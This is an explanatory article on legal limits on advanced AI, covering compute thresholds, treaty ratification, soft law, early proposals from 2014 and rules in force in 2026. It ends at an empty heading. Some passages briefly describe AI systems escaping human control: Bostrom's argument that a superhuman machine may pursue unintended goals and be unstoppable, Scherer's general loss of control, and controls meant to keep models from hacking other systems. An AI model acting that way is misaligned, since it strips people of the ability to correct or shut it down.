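# International governance of advanced AI: the missing legal limit on machine intelligence and the proposals for global coordination

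## What would count as a binding limit on machine intelligence

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the treaties, laws, declarations and company promises that shape how people build and use AI across borders. Much of it concerns ordinary matters such as privacy, discrimination and product safety. A newer part concerns AI that may come to exceed human ability, and whether governments should agree to slow or stop its development. The main worry about such AI is loss of control, where people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

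In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. A day later, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, urged the Security Council to agree on global safety rules, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But "rules" can mean anything from an outright ban to an annual company filing, and very few measures called rules would stop anyone from building a more capable machine.

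### Training, running and counting

A modern AI system is built on a model, a very large file of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text, images or other data, and a program measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, then adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. Training a leading model is rare and expensive and requires a data centre full of specialised chips, while running it happens every time a user types something.

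Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. FLOP measure an amount of work, like kilometres driven. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed, and people often confuse the two.

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the correction. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

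6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 17 days for the training run. Running the same model takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run uses as much computation as some 30 billion such answers.

That gap is why lawmakers like to attach duties to training, which is one large job done in a few large data centers. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty or ban applies, gives them a specific number to write into law. Training computation has become a somewhat worse guide to a model's ability since developers learned to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies, which moves some of the computation from training to running.

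A frontier model is a model among the most capable of its time. The definition is meant to shift as models improve, so a law that uses the term needs a more specific criterion, either a compute threshold or a test. The United States chose a test in a voluntary scheme of June 2026. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a group that includes the National Security Agency is to develop a secret benchmark, and the agency will then decide which models count as frontier models. Developers cannot determine on their own whether their models qualify, although companies in the scheme may ask.

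### Four things a rule can limit

Rules for cars illustrate these distinctions. A speed limit outside a school restricts use. A ban on engines that can push a car past 200 km/h restricts capability, and it applies even if the owner never drives the car. Fuel rationing restricts an input. A duty to crash-test each design and publish the results restricts the maker's conduct.

AI rules can be divided the same way. Use rules cover what people do with a system, such as whether a court may let it set a prison sentence. Capability limits cover what a system is able to do, regardless of how anyone intends to use it. Input rules cover the chips and training computation used to build it. Conduct rules require developers to do things such as test their systems, report on them and protect them from theft.

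Input rules are the easiest to mistake for capability limits. A ban on training runs above some number of FLOP is meant to limit capability, but it uses computation as a proxy. If researchers find a way to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, the same ban will permit much stronger machines.

A conduct rule can also become a limit on capability. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities regulates only conduct. If the rule also forbids the release of any model that shows those abilities, it begins to limit capability, but only partly, because the developer may still build the model and run it in-house. A full capability limit would forbid the system from existing at all.

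### How a treaty comes to bind

Within a country, a legislature can set a binding limit by passing a statute, which courts enforce. No legislature has authority over states, so they bind themselves by consent. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for doing so and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title.

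Negotiators settle a text, and governments sign it. A signature can be enough to bind states to a routine agreement between two countries, but it usually isn't enough for weightier treaties. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that signing such a treaty shows a state's willingness to continue the process and obliges it, in good faith, not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state formally consents to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty. The delay gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

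Even then, the treaty may not yet bind anyone. A treaty enters into force under its own terms, commonly after a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties also require that particular kinds of state be among them. An AI treaty could require both the United States and China, so that neither would have to hold back without the other, but this would also give each a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

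Once in force, the treaty binds its parties, and they cannot use their domestic law to excuse failing to perform it. It creates no duties for other states without their consent. A party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or if all the other parties agree. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, the United Nations convention allows it only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

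The remedies for a breach are fairly limited. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a serious violation, the other may suspend or end the treaty. When there are more parties, the options are similar but subject to more conditions. The convention sets no fine. This is an odd remedy for a treaty that bans a dangerous machine, because when one party cheats, the honest parties gain permission to build the machine too. Drafters who want stronger remedies have to write them into the treaty.

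### Why the US Senate matters

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so a treaty without the United States would leave out a large part of frontier AI development. The President negotiates and signs treaties, but the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, 34 can block a treaty.

Delay can also block a treaty without a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may decline to act. The treaty then remains available for consideration from one Congress to the next, indefinitely. If it reaches the floor, senators may amend the text or attach reservations to their consent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went to the Senate in 1994, and Hathaway (2008), in the *Yale Law Journal*, found that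 a small but determined opposition was still blocking it more than a decade later.

The United States makes most of its international commitments without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Presidents regularly conclude executive agreements, which also bind the country under international law (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Both houses of Congress approve some of these agreements through the ordinary legislative process.

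Treaties and executive agreements bind the state, but many of their provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. A limit on what private laboratories may build would probably need such a law, whether the President used a treaty or an executive agreement. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although Mulligan notes that its courts and executive branch treat much of it as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states.

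### Soft law and company pledges

Governments often want to agree on something without binding themselves. *The Choice of a Treaty* describes soft law as a convenient label for non-binding instruments written in the language of rules, such as conference declarations, General Assembly resolutions, codes of conduct and guidelines. These instruments are attractive because they are simpler and faster to make than a treaty, and more participants can take part in the process.

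An agreement's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. States often use the word "declaration" to signal that they do not mean to create obligations, yet the United Nations Treaty Collection lists the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China as a treaty. An agreement is binding if the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, and that intent can be hard to establish.

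Soft law, such as a declaration, can shape a later statute. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), points out that more than 40 countries have endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that national strategies cite those principles. But a government that ignores a declaration breaks no law until such a statute exists.

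A company's pledge is even further from a treaty, since no state has promised anything. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The Hindustan Times reported that it is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, warns that such promises can still have indirect legal effects. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, or as a misstatement to investors if the company is listed. Customers can copy the terms into contracts, and a court may come to see them as the normal standard of care. These effects all depend on some other law that already binds the company, and none stops it from openly withdrawing the pledge.

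### Four questions, tried on three invented rules

Most instruments can be sorted quickly by asking whom they bind, what they limit, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The examples below apply these questions to three made-up national laws.

| | No employer may let an AI system alone decide to fire someone | Developers must report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nobody may build or run a system that scores above 90 on a set test |
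|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Employers | Developers with very large data centres | Everyone in the country |
| What it limits | Use | Conduct (an input sets the trigger) | Capability |
| Who checks | Labour courts, after a complaint | A regulator, who can compare reports with chip sales and electricity use | An examiner with access to the system |
| What follows a breach | Compensation or the job back | A fine | Shutdown, perhaps prosecution |

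Suppose that a company builds a machine that outperforms every human at every mental task. The company complies with the firing rule if a manager makes the decision on each dismissal, and with the reporting rule if it sent in the report. Only the ban on high scores makes the machine itself illegal, so only that rule is a capability limit. The other two may still be good laws, and they may even slow a developer down.

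The score ban has the weakest answers in the rest of the table. It needs a test that tracks the ability people fear, which is hard to design, and an examiner may learn the score only after the forbidden system exists. The ban also applies only within one country. If it became a treaty, the first question would have two answers, because the treaty would bind states and each state would then have to bind its own companies. The third question would also be harder to answer, since governments would have to check one another as well as the laboratories.

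### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

A capability limit can be defined without a score. Several proposals use the term "superintelligence" instead, which has had two quite different meanings since September 2026.

In its technical sense, superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in ways that would matter in court. The one in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* requires machines to surpass people in every domain. The American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, as described by Scripps News, requires this only for most tasks, and also covers any system capable of planning humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A machine that surpassed people at nearly everything except writing comedy would meet the bill's definition but not Business Today's.

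The second meaning comes from the US government and includes no capability threshold. In his General Assembly speech on 22 September, Trump complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The White House says it made the change because the old name undersells today's systems. The Hindustan Times, in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, attributed the change to the technology's unpopularity with American voters.

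The order changes little in law, as its full text in the Hindustan Times shows. It uses "SI" to mean what the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That arguably includes an email spam filter. A ban on "super intelligence" in this sense would outlaw much of the software industry, which nobody proposes.

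The definition may change. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new one, but Arnold & Porter stress that only Congress can alter the statute. The order places no duty on private parties, but Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

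The bill writes "superintelligence" as one word and the order writes it as two, which helps a little for now, but a document's content is a safer guide. The accord that the six companies signed has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its four layers of controls and audits all regulate the companies' conduct and do not limit what they may build.

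## The law around 2014 and the first calls for limits

In 2014, no known law anywhere limited how capable a machine could be. American lawmakers had started to write rules for machines that act on their own, mainly cars and weapons, but each rule covered only one use. Outside government, a handful of scientists, lawyers and businesspeople had begun to worry about much more capable AI. Most wanted research or some kind of oversight, and hardly anyone proposed a legal limit.

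### Self-driving cars

The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011) that a car may lawfully drive itself unless a law forbids it. The same default applied to the rest of AI, where no statute required permission to build a more intelligent machine.

Nevada removed any doubt about its own roads in June 2011 with Assembly Bill 511, which passed by 36 votes to 6 in one house and 20 to 1 in the other. Calo, in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* (2011), thought it was the first law to officially sanction driverless cars. Popular Science's *Nevada Is the First State to Pass Driverless Car Legislation* (2011) mentioned "a healthy dose of lobbying by Google". The lobbying makes sense, since the law was mostly permissive. It directed a state department to write regulations that would let autonomous vehicles onto the highways. The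 Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2013) required those regulations to cover insurance, minimum safety standards and the areas open to testing.

The Nevada law also defined AI. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.020* (2011), it meant using computers to "enable a machine to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". That would cover a simple chatbot from the 1960s but might miss a machine that solved problems in ways no human would. The definition did little harm because it was used only to help define a self-driving car. It is not in the list of definitions in the current chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2024).

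California followed with the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), which opens with a finding that the state did not prohibit or specifically regulate self-driving cars and wanted to encourage them. For tests, the law required a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately, and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. To go beyond testing, a manufacturer had to apply to the motor vehicle department and certify, among other things, that the driver could easily switch the system off, that the car would give an alert if the system failed, and that a recorder would keep at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision.

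The California bill defines autonomous technology as technology with the "capability" to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. Aids such as lane-keeping and emergency braking fall outside the definition if they cannot do this. The rules therefore cover cars with this capability, but don't limit it. The department could approve cars with nobody in the driver's seat and set extra requirements for them.

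Nevada later relaxed its rules. In 2013 it required a human operator who could take control immediately during tests (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.070*, 2014). In 2017 it allowed fully autonomous cars on its highways if they could detect a malfunction and bring themselves to a safe stop, according to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). That law set a minimum level of ability rather than a cap.

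### Autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) is a directive on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist.

The main clause required that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not define "appropriate", which left the department a lot of discretion. It also required rigorous testing of hardware and software. But it excluded cyberspace systems and unarmed drones, so an autonomous hacking program fell outside the policy however capable it was.

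A Department of Defense directive of this kind governs the department's own conduct, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. In January 2023, the department replaced the 2012 text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the clause on human judgment.

The 2012 directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on such weapons. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the directive was at first glance a "stony rejection" of the ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use these weapons under certain guidelines. That reading seems fair, since the directive tells commanders how to use them.

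### Aircraft, medical devices and the courts

Aviation law dealt with drones and autopilots. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the aviation regulator to plan for civilian drones in ordinary airspace. It defined an unmanned aircraft as one in which no human can intervene from inside or on the aircraft. That definition covers both a remote-controlled toy and a drone that plans its own route, regardless of the machine's intelligence. Older safety rules for airliners require that each pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly.

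American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets stricter requirements for riskier devices. A company therefore had to deal with the FDA if it sold software to find tumours in X-rays, but not if it sold equally powerful image-recognition software to sort holiday photographs.

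Everything else was left to ordinary tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. The victim must prove carelessness in a negligence case, but not under strict liability, which often applies to defective products. The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer more careful, but neither doctrine forbids building a highly capable machine.

### Geneva and the European Union

In May 2014, governments held their first expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This United Nations treaty restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban, while Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of possible advantages of such weapons. The meeting was informal and created no obligations, and the talks went on for more than a decade. The proposed ban would have restricted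 only one use of the underlying software, which could still have recognised people or vehicles for civilian purposes.

In September 2014, RoboLaw, a research project funded by the European Union, published guidelines on regulating robotics. The researchers examined specific applications, including self-driving cars, surgical robots, prostheses and robots that care for the elderly. They favoured rules fitted to each application over a single law for all robots. The guidelines were advice to lawmakers and were not legally binding.

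### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk

On 1 May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published an opinion piece in the *Independent* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks. They complained that few researchers outside small non-profit institutes were studying the problem seriously. They wanted more research but did not propose a legal limit on AI.

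That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a long and careful case for the worry. He argued that a machine can pursue its programmers' objective in ways they never intended, and that if it is much more intelligent than they are, they may be unable to stop it. Much of the book is about how to control such a machine. On policy, Bostrom favoured trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. He had also helped build an early mathematical model of how a race between AI developers erodes safety.

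Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, brought the subject to a much larger audience. On 2 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recounts. On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was "increasingly inclined" to want some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level".

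Several months before his remark at MIT, Musk had joined the advisory board of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival. He had also invested in the AI company Vicarious, partly, he said, to keep an eye on the field. But his remark was short and hedged. He didn't say what the overseers should look at or whether they should be able to stop anything, so either a reporting duty or a ban would have fit what he said.

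### Why Scherer thought AI was hard to regulate in advance

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer in private practice, tried to work out what such oversight would involve. He wrote that AI had risen in a "regulatory vacuum". Four states and the District of Columbia had approved driverless cars, but he otherwise found very few laws written for the particular problems of AI, and almost no court standards on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

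Scherer began with the problem of defining AI. People tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, as happened with chess. Defining AI as a machine that pursues goals doesn't help much, since a stamping machine arguably has the goal of stamping. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human performed them, which he admitted was circular.

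Foreseeability is another problem. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, and an AI system can produce results that its designers did not expect. Scherer's example was C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer. It found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide than the cancerous cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Designers want unexpected results like this, but if a system keeps learning after its sale, a court might decide that its later experiences caused the harm, and the victim may then have nobody to sue.

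Scherer distinguished a local loss of control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a general loss of control, in which nobody can. If a bank can no longer stop its own trading program but the stock exchange can still disconnect it, the loss is local and the exchange can limit the damage. After a general loss, there may be no way to disconnect the system, and compensating victims would be a poor remedy if the result were a catastrophe.

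This argues for acting before harm occurs, which lawyers call ex ante regulation. Scherer listed four features of AI research that make it difficult:

- It can be discreet, because a programmer needs no reactor or smokestack that an inspector could see.
- It can be diffuse, with contributors scattered across several countries.
- It can be discrete, which here means that people build the parts separately and may never know where others will use them.
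- It can be opaque, because outsiders often can't inspect the code or see how the parts interact.

He illustrated the middle two with scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Contributors had changed it more than 18,000 times by April 2015, and the changes made on one day came from at least four countries. A law in one of those countries would apply to only some of the contributors. A company that disliked its home country's rules could also move its AI work abroad.

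Scherer countered his own argument by noting that large companies were already taking over the field. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014. If computing power turned out to be crucial, he wrote, only governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years. That has held up better than the picture of a programmer in a dorm room, at least for frontier models. The opacity remains, and scattered developers can still build smaller systems.

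### Certification tied to liability

Scherer's plan split the work according to what each institution does well. Legislators would set the goals, because they have democratic legitimacy but little technical knowledge. An agency would write the detailed standards and check individual systems, because it can hire specialists and act before anyone is hurt. Courts would decide who pays for harm, because they are good at establishing what happened in one case, though they have to wait for someone to sue and the hired experts on each side may confuse a jury.

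He called the proposed statute the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. It would let a developer submit a system for certification, along with its source code and test results. Agency staff would run their own tests and assess factors such as the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals matched human interests, and whether people could keep control of it. The agency could limit a certificate to particular settings, but it could not ban an uncertified system.

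Liability would create the pressure to seek certification. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and harms a patient. If the system has a certificate, the patient must prove that someone was negligent in designing, making or operating it. If those responsible are insolvent, the patient can claim the unpaid damages from a fund run by the agency.

If the product is uncertified, the patient doesn't need to prove negligence, and she can collect the full $2 million from any one company in the chain of development, sale and operation. That company must then try to recover part of the money from the others. A distributor would therefore hesitate to handle an uncertified product, even if the developer was willing to take the risk.

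The certificate would apply only to the version the agency had examined. If a company changed the system, a court would determine when it stopped matching the certified design. Defendants involved before that point would keep their protection, and those involved afterwards would face strict liability.

Developers would also need room to experiment before they applied. Tests that followed the agency's rules would be exempt from strict liability. Scherer suggested that the rules might forbid tests on networked computers or on machines above a certain level of computing power. The limit on computing power is the closest his plan comes to a compute threshold, but it would have applied only to protected tests, so a developer who accepted strict liability could apparently ignore it.

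The plan is sensible for errors that cost money but much weaker against the danger that Musk and Bostrom had in mind. A company has little reason to fear a larger damages bill if it expects its system to be safe, or if a disaster would bankrupt it anyway. Scherer wrote that if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk, a stricter regime might be necessary, like the one for drugs. Companies cannot sell a drug without the FDA's approval, but a similar rule for AI would restrict only the sale of a system.

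### Other proposals, from an advisory office to a global "nanny"

Calo proposed a milder measure in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2014. Separate agencies were dealing with cars, drones and medical robots, and none had enough expertise. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars accelerated on their own, for example, the transport department had to borrow engineers from NASA. Calo's commission would advise other agencies, bring experts together and support research. It would not enforce rules at first, so it would not have set any limits by itself.

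In a 2013 article in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*, the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a binding international treaty on technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, including bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He suggested tools such as a body of experts, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publications. Most of these would regulate how scientists work. They suit laboratories that handle dangerous organisms better than they suit software, because, as Scherer argued, AI research can be done without visible facilities.

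In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people and connected to worldwide surveillance. It would stop anyone from creating more advanced AI or other dangerous technologies until people understood them better, and then hand over control. Unlike the other proposals, this one would have enforced a limit on machine intelligence. But people would first have had to build a machine above human level and give it enormous power, and doing that safely would have meant already solving much of the problem.

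Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected such ideas in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. The paper groups the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on a system, and choices about its internal design. The actions by society include regulating research, giving up the technology altogether, and outlawing the production of more powerful computers. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed the last of these, an early form of input limit. The idea of stopping AI by law existed by 2014, but it was one entry in an academic survey, and no legislature had taken it up.

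### Why legislators waited

Many specialists thought superhuman AI was too remote to need a law. Scherer reported that most AI researchers still expected human-level AI to require fundamentally new ideas. He quoted the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had written in 2009 that "major technological thresholds" remained to be crossed before policymakers should treat even human-like AI as a serious possibility. Wallach and Allen took the harms of existing machines seriously, and the early statutes addressed those harms.

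In *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*, an essay of November 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people saw rapid progress on one narrow task and wrongly assumed that a machine with its own intentions was close. If he was right about the timing, a limit in 2014 would have been pointless and might have obstructed useful work. Legislators had no good way to check either his forecast or Bostrom's fears.

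Lawmakers also had practical reasons to wait. They relied on short hearings and lobbyists for technical advice, and the few people who understood the newest systems could earn much more in industry than at an agency. The field kept changing direction, so Scherer warned that a rule might take effect only after a product had caused harm or become obsolete. States also wanted to attract business. California's legislature wrote into its law that it aimed to encourage self-driving cars, and Nevada's legislature later described its own reforms in similar terms.

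Competition between countries made a limit even less attractive. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had argued in the early 1990s that a law against human-level AI would ensure that someone else got it first. A treaty is the obvious answer to that problem, but Scherer discussed one only in a footnote. He pointed to the failures of the Doha trade talks and the Copenhagen climate conference, and thought a treaty was unlikely unless countries had already set up national regulatory systems or strongly agreed that AI posed a risk of global catastrophe.

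## Which rules bind in 2026, and what they limit

By the end of 2026, AI developers had far more laws to follow than in 2014. The European Union, China and several American states now regulate AI models or services directly, and governments have signed two treaties on AI. Most of these rules forbid particular uses or require developers to test, document and report. A few provisions come closer to limiting capability, but none sets a general ceiling on it.

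### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states and covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. It sets conditions for other uses, such as screening job applicants.

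A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new one has had to write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish their model's parameters under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

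A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would be below this threshold. Training it on twice the data would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put it above the threshold.

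A developer can continue a training run that crosses the threshold, but it must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The developer of a designated model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These rules all govern conduct, although which developers have to follow them depends on a measure of capability.

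The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can demand access to a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The Act mostly begins to apply when a model reaches the market, which leaves a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control. It exempts earlier research and development, and it exempts military systems altogether. Its preamble treats some in-house use as a market release, for instance when the use affects people's rights. But a company that trained an extremely capable model and only studied it in the laboratory would probably have very few obligations under the Act.

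A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details of the duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk, partly by what a model can do, and not to go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Because the companies define the tiers themselves, the code's effectiveness depends on their judgement.

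### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not yet bind anyone, though the Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count toward those three. It enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more parties had ratified before the end of October, it could not have entered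 into force before February 2027.

If the convention enters into force, it will require governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's duties or address the risks by other appropriate measures. Norway has declared it will apply the duties, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the convention adds little to what already binds companies in Europe.

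The convention also exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence. Each party must consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party itself judges incompatible with human rights.

Enforcement would be weak. The treaty sets up a conference of its parties, which can interpret the text and monitor how governments apply it, but *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, points out that the conference is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. It cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far serves mostly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting human rights when they sign, and the difficult domestic work comes later, at ratification. That seems a fair explanation for why so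 many signed and so few ratified.

### China's rules on public services

China regulates AI through narrower rules instead of one general statute. The most important one for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It binds companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies must keep their systems from producing content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the government, and must take steps against discrimination and false information.

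A service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a company cannot safely launch a major chatbot without completing both steps. The regulator can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service, and it can impose fines under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

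For the assessment, a technical standard requires the company to test its model against 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should decline.

China sets a minimum score for acceptable answers, whereas the invented law would prohibit any system scoring above 90 on a set test. A more capable model may pass China's test more easily. The Interim Measures also do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not limit what a laboratory can build for internal use.

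China's newer rules change little. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks. An official safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers, but it is guidance and carries no penalty.

### The American federal government, from a duty to a handshake

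The United States briefly required companies to report frontier models to the federal government. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, along with its safety test results and the measures protecting it from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP.

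The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second to report its location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the reporting threshold for training runs, 10²⁶ operations, in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, so it would take about a month. Officials could therefore learn about a suitable cluster before anyone used it for a reportable training run.

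None of this restricted training. A company could exceed the threshold by any amount as long as it told the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Trump could do this without Congress because it was an executive order rather than a statute.

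The June 2026 scheme, which uses a secret benchmark, is voluntary. Developers may let the government examine frontier models before release, but those that stay out break no law. Biden's order set a public numerical threshold and imposed a legal duty on developers.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 added some promises. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. The single page asks each company for four layers of oversight:

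- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Hindustan Times lists Microsoft's chief executive, the head of the chip maker AMD and Amazon's founder among the attendees who left without signing.

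The accord's wording is loose, even for a voluntary document. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted by Nautilus, noted that it does not define terms such as "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or give any way to measure them. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall pointed out that it also sets no consequences for a breach. A company could therefore set itself an easy standard, pass its own audit and comply fully with the accord. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and outside auditors could be useful if that happens.

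### Illinois, California and New York

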